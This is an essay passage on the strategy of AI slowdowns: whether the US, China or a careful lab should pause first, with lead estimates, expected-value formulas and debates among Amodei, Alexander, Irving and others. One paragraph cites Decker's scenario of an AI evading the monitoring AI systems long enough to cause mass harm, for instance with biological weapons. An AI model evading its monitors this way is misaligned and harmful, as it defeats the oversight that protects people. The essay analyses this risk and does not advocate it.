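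Even a sincere American slowdown could look like an attempt to preserve the country's lead. If both countries delayed their next models by six weeks, China would still be as far behind as before. Western readers have also noticed an interest in preserving that lead in Dario Amodei's thinking. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his proposed alliance of democracies, walled off from autocracies by supply chains and export controls, as "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

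A common limit on capability would distribute the sacrifice differently, because American developers would reach it first and wait while Chinese developers caught up. Beijing would probably find this fairer, and many American politicians would find it unacceptable for the same reason.

Chinese restraint, by contrast, may look like weakness. If DeepSeek postponed a large training run, American officials would ask whether it had enough chips. Export controls make a shortage a more plausible explanation. The better the controls work, the less a Chinese pause reveals about China's intentions, since even a developer eager to race might have had to stop.

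### How much slowing does the American lead allow?

Amodei proposes that democracies slow down only as much as their lead allows. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him as calling China the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI and writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". In November, he rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

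On this view, the American lead limits how long the United States can delay its AI development, and that lead is currently small. Epoch AI's average estimate puts Chinese models seven months behind. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, the lead would last seven months under a complete American halt, 14 months at half speed, and 28 months at three-quarters speed. The total delay to American development would be seven months in every case.

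Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but the average lead is less than a year, so the United States could not delay that long without falling behind. The 14-month gap at the top of Epoch AI's range would allow a delay of one year but not two. With the average lead, the United States could delay only about 17 weeks if it wanted to stay three months ahead, and a six-week delay by every American developer would use up about a third of that time. Amodei's target therefore probably requires China to slow down as well, unless the lead grows.

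The American lead may be growing. Moonshot's best model came close to Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index in July, but its successor was well behind the leaders by December. Index points can't be converted precisely into months, and one company's results can't settle the question. Still, AI may now be speeding up American research more than Chinese research. If American developers were progressing one and a half times as fast as Chinese ones, they could slow down by a third and keep the same lead.

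The United States has a much larger advantage in computing. Anthropic describes the democracies' lead as "substantial" and attributes it to innovation and export controls. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At equal efficiency, a training run that took a month at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger. This comparison doesn't measure the gap between the countries, because it covers only two sites and China could divide a run among several.

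A pause doesn't use up a lead in chips the way it does a lead in models. After a three-month pause, the United States would still have more computing power with which to make up the lost time. That computing power is the closest thing in AI to the nuclear forces that Osgood let a first mover keep. Beijing might not find this very reassuring, because the same chips would let the United States speed up suddenly.

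One can also reverse Amodei's argument and say that a country with a lead gives up less by taking the first step. A two-week delay would use up about a fifteenth of a seven-month US lead. As in the assurance game, the less a side gives up by moving first, the lower the chance of reciprocation it needs to justify the move. In laboratory experiments, people reciprocate most when the first mover is stronger than they are, which also supports the leader moving first.

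The case for going first is also stronger if Washington is right that Chinese developers progress partly by distilling American models, because they will have less to learn from when American progress slows. Suppose that 40% of Chinese progress depends on American models and falls in proportion to American progress. If the United States then worked at half speed, Chinese progress would drop by 20%, and a seven-month lead would last 23 months instead of 14. By then the slowdown would have given the United States almost an extra year, close to the minimum Amodei wants.

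The 40% figure is invented, and people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in their progress. But an official who considers distillation the main reason for China's success should worry less than others about being overtaken during a slowdown, because a company can catch up by copying but has to find its own methods to get ahead.

The lead therefore seems large enough for several small first steps but too small for a long unilateral pause. Someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others might refuse even the small steps, because any lost time could then be decisive.

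### Who would have to respond?

A company can slow down without slowing its country. The American lead over China depends on whichever American developer is ahead, so a delay at Anthropic hardly changes it if OpenAI or Google is close behind and keeps going. The United States therefore loses little from Anthropic's delay, but the Chinese government also has little to reciprocate.

A company's restraint also does not bind its government's armed forces. According to Fudan University, the Defense Department announced agreements in May to use AI from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, on its classified networks. The department could therefore continue without Anthropic, which was not one of the eight.

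Chinese observers may not separate companies from the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. An observer who thinks this way could interpret an American company's delay as government policy. But when the president says America won't slow down, they might decide the delay is a trick.

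| Who slows down | What this restrains | What can continue | What would count as a comparable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | Its own development | Its American rivals and government projects | A similar delay by one Chinese company |
| The US government | All American developers and its own projects | Developers in other countries | A Chinese order covering its companies and state projects |
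| One Chinese company | Its own development | Its Chinese rivals and government projects | A similar delay by one American company |
| The Chinese government | All Chinese developers and its own projects | Developers in other countries | An American order covering its companies and government projects |

The September accord doesn't fill this gap, because it is voluntary and only American companies signed it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI. A movement like this could make restraint more attractive to American politicians, but Beijing would still need to see what those politicians did.

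The US government has already shown that it can act quickly. In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because an export-control order required it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The order's purpose was to keep powerful AI away from foreigners, so it would hardly have reassured China. But if the US government can stop access to a finished model, it could probably also find a way to delay the next one.

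In a first exchange, Beijing could announce a ban on large-scale distillation of American models and invite Washington to respond in some form. American developers could check for compliance without sending inspectors to China by looking for a fall in suspicious queries on their own systems, although determined companies could disguise some of the traffic. Washington could then order all American developers to postpone their next large training runs by two weeks and let Beijing verify the delay. If Washington is right about how much China gains from distillation, both steps would slow AI a little, and neither government would have to begin by trusting the other's promises about superintelligence.

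## Does slowing alone cost more influence than it gains?

Some of the people most worried about AI would welcome a mutual slowdown but think it is a mistake for one side to slow down first. They argue that if a careful company slows down alone, it barely delays dangerous AI and gives up most of its influence over how others build it.

### Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone

Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, five months before it delayed one of its own training runs. Its paper *When AI builds itself* disclosed that Anthropic engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, and warned that AI might become able to build its own successors before most institutions are ready. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads Anthropic's research institute, wrote that a pause would let society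 catch up, along with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act on human values and intentions.

Felstead notes that Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. But it saw much less value in pausing alone. In a passage quoted by the newspaper Dawn, the company conceded that one developer could pause immediately, but said this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it thought was missing. Olson and Schechner, reporting for *The Wall Street Journal*, quote a blunter line: "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead."

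Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a reckless one and pauses for six months. The world then reaches any given level of AI three months later than it would have, but the reckless company gets there first. Customers move to the better model, so the careful company earns less and can buy fewer chips. Some of its researchers leave to work on the most capable systems, and those who stay have to study models weaker than the dangerous ones. Legislators who want to know what the newest AI can do ask the new leader. Smaller developers copy the new leader's safety practices, however weak. If AI is speeding up AI research, the gap keeps growing because the reckless company has the better model to do research with.

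Losing influence would be especially serious for Anthropic, because Amodei justifies building frontier AI partly by the "Race to the Top". In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei describes this as using "market-like forces" to spread Anthropic's practices, and denies that it means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. A company that has stopped competing can't put much market pressure on others.

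This is also a convenient argument for a company that wants to keep going. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic's statement was "a genuine call to slow down". The argument could be right whatever Anthropic's motives. A more serious problem is that, as Felstead points out, each company might believe it is more careful than its competitors, and each would then conclude that it should continue.

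Offering to stop once the others have stopped doesn't solve this, because every company can sincerely make that offer while they all keep racing. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was simply because none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

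### Spending a lead instead of giving it up

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, argues in *Against SURA* (2026) that a careful company should keep its lead now and use it later. SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") is his name for the view that stopping alone is the only ethical course, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. On this view, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop regardless of what its rivals do, its employees must quit even if they work on alignment, and a country must restrict AI even if other countries don't.

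Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that he hopes would last for decades. Under Plan C, the fallback if nobody can arrange one, the companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasted, and "burn the lead" on alignment research. They would then release what they hoped was an aligned superintelligence just before the others caught up.

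The lead might be six months if one such company is well ahead, or two months if two of them are narrowly ahead. Alexander wants them to use it as late as possible, because they could then do their research with AI systems that are nearly superintelligent. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world without a global pause. A company that stops now and falls behind would have no lead to use later.

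Some invented numbers illustrate why this worries him. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 90% if the main rivals slow down together, 40% if the race continues with a careful company in front, and 30% if it continues after that company has dropped back. If mutual slowing has only a 5% chance, the overall chance of a good outcome is 42.5%, and almost nine-tenths of that comes from cases where the race continues. If the careful company stops and drops back, and this doubles the chance of mutual slowing to 10%, the overall chance falls to 36%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with most of the essay but accepts that many of the good outcomes may come from Plan C, and considers this Alexander's strongest point.

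Plan C also has a weakness, because companies would have to stop racing just when winning seems closest. Abraham and colleagues found that restraint in a prisoner's dilemma becomes harder to sustain at that stage. Alexander has since accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on their joint pause. A company that has never paused, and has argued for years that pausing alone is pointless, would also have little practice at pausing.

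The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) agrees with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety* and explains how a lead helps with safety. He thinks the most likely disaster is an AI that evades the other AI systems monitoring it for long enough to cause great harm, perhaps with biological weapons. A company can reduce that risk by spending more on monitoring or by waiting when something looks dangerous, but only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

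Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, so he would save the lead for later. He compares a pause now to OpenAI's decision in 2019 not to release its GPT-2 model, which seems silly in hindsight. That example doesn't support his argument very well, though. OpenAI held back a model and was still able to launch ChatGPT three years later, so its caution hardly cost it the race. (Mechanize, a company that is hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, but Decker says his views are independent of it.)

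His best point is that nobody will ever know for certain that they have solved alignment, so a pause that lasts until the problem is solved could last forever. This is a good reason to give a pause an end date, but not to avoid pausing.

### How likely must a response be?

We can work out how likely a response must be for a first move to pay. Let *p*₀ be the chance of mutual slowing if the company carries on as before, and *p* the chance if it moves first. Let *G* be the gain from mutual slowing compared with a continued race, and *L* the loss if the company moves and nobody matches it. Carrying on is then worth *p*₀*G* on average, and moving first is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Moving first pays if:

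(*p* − *p*₀)*G* > (1 − *p*)*L*

This is the same as *p* > (*p*₀*G* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*). In the example above, mutual slowing raises the chance of a good outcome by 50 percentage points, from 40% to 90%, and an unmatched stop lowers it by 10 points, from 40% to 30%. In units of five points, *G* = 10 and *L* = 2. With *p*₀ = 0.05, *p* must exceed 2.5/12, or about 0.21, so the first move has to roughly quadruple the chance of mutual slowing. If a time limit on the pause cuts *L* to 0.5, *p* only has to exceed about 0.10, roughly double the original chance.

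The table shows how the answer changes with different beliefs about AI. The chance of mutual slowing without a first move is 5% in every row.

| Belief | Good outcome if rivals slow together | If the race continues with the careful company in front | If it moved alone and nobody followed | Chance of mutual slowing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| A time limit protects most of the lead | 90% | 40% | 37.5% | 10% |
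| Alignment is almost hopeless in a race | 90% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Alignment is fairly easy | 90% | 85% | 80% | 53% |
| The company is no more careful than its rivals | 90% | 40% | 40% | Anything above 5% |

People who are pessimistic about alignment should therefore be much more willing to slow down first. They expect that even a careful company would probably fail at alignment, so losing influence matters little to them and more time would help a great deal. Optimists gain little from a mutual slowdown, so even a small loss of influence can outweigh the benefit.

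This explains much of the disagreement between Amodei and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose plans Alexander sorted into A and C. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that a full pause is infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowing, far more than the American lead over China allows. If Lifland is right, using up a lead of a few months gives alignment researchers only a small fraction of the time they need, and there is much less reason to protect that lead.

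### Limiting what the first mover loses

AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, concentrates on reducing *L*. Irving complains that Alexander attacked a strawman, and that Alexander admits this deep in the essay. Few companies would stop forever, dismiss their researchers and watch their rivals win. Irving proposes something much more limited:

- A frontier company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on improving capabilities too.
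- It defines the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everybody else. It offers to strengthen the definition over time with other companies and countries.
- It moves the affected staff to alignment and products.
- If its pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

This conditional pause addresses most of the losses described earlier. Staff working on products can keep customers from leaving, at least for a while, and the company keeps its researchers. Alignment work speeds up. The main remaining loss is time. A company three months ahead that paused for eight weeks would still be about five weeks ahead when it resumed, so it could still use up the rest of its lead later, as Alexander wants.

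The loss could be smaller still if the company stopped only part of its work. Lifland reports that, in his group's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the model is roughly right, Anthropic gave up much less of its lead than six weeks suggests, but a less trustworthy company could also have done the same without losing much. Irving's fuller pause would be a better test of a company's intentions because it stops more of the work.

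Falling behind also reduces influence gradually. Mowshowitz points out that a company can run the race to the top from second place, and he reads Amodei as admitting this. Anthropic's history supports the point. It lost the lead in consumer AI by holding back its first Claude model, but was a frontier leader four years later. Progress was slower then, and AI wasn't yet doing much of the research, so a company might find it harder to recover from the same mistake today. The risk of falling behind is therefore a good reason to limit the length of a pause, but not to rule one out.

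Adding a time limit may lower *p* as well as *L*, though, because a rival can wait for the pause to end, as the Reagan administration did with Gorbachev's moratorium. With the values above, an eight-week pause that raised the chance of mutual slowing from 5% to 12% would be worth 0.26 more than carrying on. An open-ended pause would be worth 0.5 more than carrying on if it raised the chance to 25%, but 0.7 less if it raised it only to 15%. The limited pause is safer for a company that can't tell whether 25% or 15% is closer to the truth, although it is less likely to change the race.

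### Is a promise to pause easier to get?

Anthropic's June offer to pause if others did seems easier to make than Irving's pause, since it commits the company to nothing until its rivals act. Irving disagrees that such a promise is strictly easier for campaigners to obtain, because keeping it requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies tend not to do.

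If a company's directors are asked to stop all large training runs on 1 March, they may refuse, but they know exactly what they would be agreeing to. A promise to stop if their main rival does is less clear. The rival might announce that it has "substantially reduced" its frontier work and moved a third of its researchers to safety, and an evaluator might confirm the staff changes but be unable to discuss the training runs. The directors would then have to decide whether this counts as stopping, whether the rival will keep it up, and whether it would have done the same anyway. Any executive who wants to keep training could find a reason to say that the condition hasn't been met.

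Irving's plan has a similar difficulty later, because the company has to judge whether anyone has matched its pause before deciding whether to resume. But by then it has already paused, which has given its rivals something definite to respond to. It could also reduce the ambiguity by saying in advance what would count as a match, although American antitrust law makes an offer with precise terms riskier.

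### Would anyone follow?

After Anthropic's June statement, a contributor to LessWrong described what a pause might set off. In this scenario, Anthropic stops developing new capabilities for three months, puts all its resources into safety and lets outsiders verify this. It says publicly that there is now a significant risk of someone accidentally creating uncontrollable AI, and asks the other companies to join it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind come under enormous pressure, because Altman and Hassabis have both said, in effect, that they would stop if the others did. Politicians start to take the danger more seriously. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers may not join, but they can't catch up much in three months.

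The contributor's main evidence was the reaction to Mythos, the model Anthropic held back in the spring because it was very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Afterwards, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute, which the contributor had previously thought unlikely. This suggests governments notice when a company gives up revenue for safety. However, founding an institute is much easier than slowing an industry, and officials may have been reacting more to what Mythos could do than to Anthropic's restraint.

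The contributor also doubted that a pause would hurt Anthropic commercially, because the company's earlier refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for every legal purpose seemed to have helped its reputation more than it hurt its revenue. A sceptic replied that this was a poor guide, because people could have explained in advance why that dispute wouldn't cost Anthropic much, but it is harder to explain why the company would lose little by stopping all work on better models.

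Others think *p* is close to zero. Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that, even without considering China, "Elon Musk would never slow down". Three months later, Musk endorsed Amodei's essay on pacing. He didn't slow down, but his endorsement shows how unreliable such confident predictions are.

By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander believes that SURA reduces even the chances of a global pause. If so, *p* is below *p*₀ and no time limit can make the move worthwhile, unless an unmatched pause is good in itself. Decker suggests one way the chances could fall. Companies are more likely to listen to people who want AI to go well and would eventually let them make profits. If campaigners say that no decent person can work for an AI company, executives may see every request for restraint as a ploy, like an enemy's request for a ceasefire while it regroups.

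That objection applies much more to condemning AI companies than to a company announcing a limited pause of its own, since a rival would have little reason to suspect Anthropic of wanting to abolish the AI industry. Mowshowitz also rejects the objection for employees, and thinks people who quit major labs and raise the alarm obviously help the cause. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help on balance even if the world ends up with Plan C, though he isn't certain. For instance, an engineer who resigned in protest might slow a reckless company slightly and make legislators more interested in a pause, but a resignation by the only alignment researcher at a careful company could do real harm.

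Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This is Irving's conditional pause on a national scale. It would give China much more to respond to than one company's delay, but the United States would lose some of its lead during the talks.

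### How different is the careful company?

The estimate of *L* depends heavily on how much better things would go if the careful company won. The LessWrong contributor argued that which company wins might hardly matter. If solving alignment just takes a clever enough AI, then whichever company takes the lead will solve it that way, since even an irresponsible company doesn't want to lose control of its AI. If alignment is extremely hard, the careful company will fail too.

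This argument leaves out the cases between easy alignment and nearly impossible alignment. Safety might be achievable but expensive, as Decker expects, so that a careful company would pay for it and a reckless one wouldn't. Alexander's argument works best in those cases, so the more likely someone thinks they are, the larger the *L* they should assign.

The careful company may also be wrong about its own character. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares Plan C with the views of a tech entrepreneur who openly wants America to dominate AI. Buterin finds Alexander's plan far more thoughtful in tone but "functionally" almost the same. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys build powerful AI as fast as they can so that they have time to do good before the bad guys catch up.

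Buterin appeals to a moral principle he learned partly from Alexander's older essays, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He borrows Alexander's distinction between symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, and asymmetric ones, such as logical debate, which favour those who are right. Racing is a symmetric weapon, because an American company can use Plan C to justify building superintelligence before China does, and a Chinese company that distrusts Americans can use it equally well to justify building superintelligence before America does.

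The principle fairly clearly favors Irving's rule. If every company followed it, they would all pause and then find that the others had paused too, whereas they could all race if each followed the rule "keep racing if you think you are the most careful". But the principle doesn't cover how a company should deal with a rival that rejects it, which is the situation Alexander is worried about.

In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said he had always preferred a pause involving governments, or failing that, one among the most careful companies. But he rejects demanding that the better side surrender when bargaining fails. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, and he would like everyone to give up nuclear weapons but wouldn't want one country to disarm while its enemies kept theirs.

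Pace thinks these comparisons leave out what the careful company is building. In one of his alternative scenarios, a company that has been working on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device, because a competitor is building one and the company's own staff are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. He asks whether an employee should stay or should quit and condemn both companies. Mowshowitz similarly puts the burden of proof on anyone who keeps helping to build something that might kill everyone.

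Both sets of comparisons assume much of what is in dispute. Comparing frontier AI to Ukraine's army assumes that it doesn't threaten to destroy the side that builds it, and comparing it to a doomsday device assumes that even a more responsible company couldn't build a safe version. Frontier AI could turn out to resemble either. The comparisons with surrender and disarmament are also better arguments against stopping permanently than against Irving's proposal of an eight-week pause, after which the company would still have its chips, staff and most recent models.

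### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that a rival either fully matches the first move or does nothing. But an unmatched pause might still persuade a rival to admit evaluators or help a safety bill pass. If it had a 30% chance of producing a partial response worth 2, the average loss would fall from 2 to 1.4, and the required chance of mutual slowing would fall from 21% to 17%. The formula also leaves out the ground that the first mover loses before a rival matches it. If that loss were 1, the required chance would instead rise from 21% to 23%.

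*L* might even be negative, meaning that an unmatched pause would do more good than harm. In the earlier example, the careful company's six-month pause delayed each new level of AI by three months, and governments might use that time well. The company would also stop pushing its rivals to move faster, and Mowshowitz counts such pressure among the harms of Anthropic's presence at the frontier.

The formula also can't settle whether it is wrong to take part in building something that might kill everyone. Someone who believes it is wrong will not change their mind because *p* is 0.15 instead of 0.21. Mowshowitz has some sympathy with this view, though he doesn't regard himself as a deontologist, a person who judges acts by moral rules and not only by their results.

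Timing may be the most important omission, because a company can't give up the same months of its lead twice. Suppose a pause now would have a 25% chance of leading to mutual slowing, which would make it worth 1.0 with the earlier values. In a year, public alarm might raise the chance to 40%, but a slowdown that began so late might be worth 6 instead of 10. Pausing then would be worth 1.2. But if there were also a 30% chance that the company had lost its lead by then and could achieve nothing by pausing, waiting would be worth only 0.84.

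Alexander and Decker would probably value later research more highly than this, because more capable AI systems could help with it. Smaller steps make the choice less extreme, since a company that gives up two weeks of a three-month lead still has most of it left to use.
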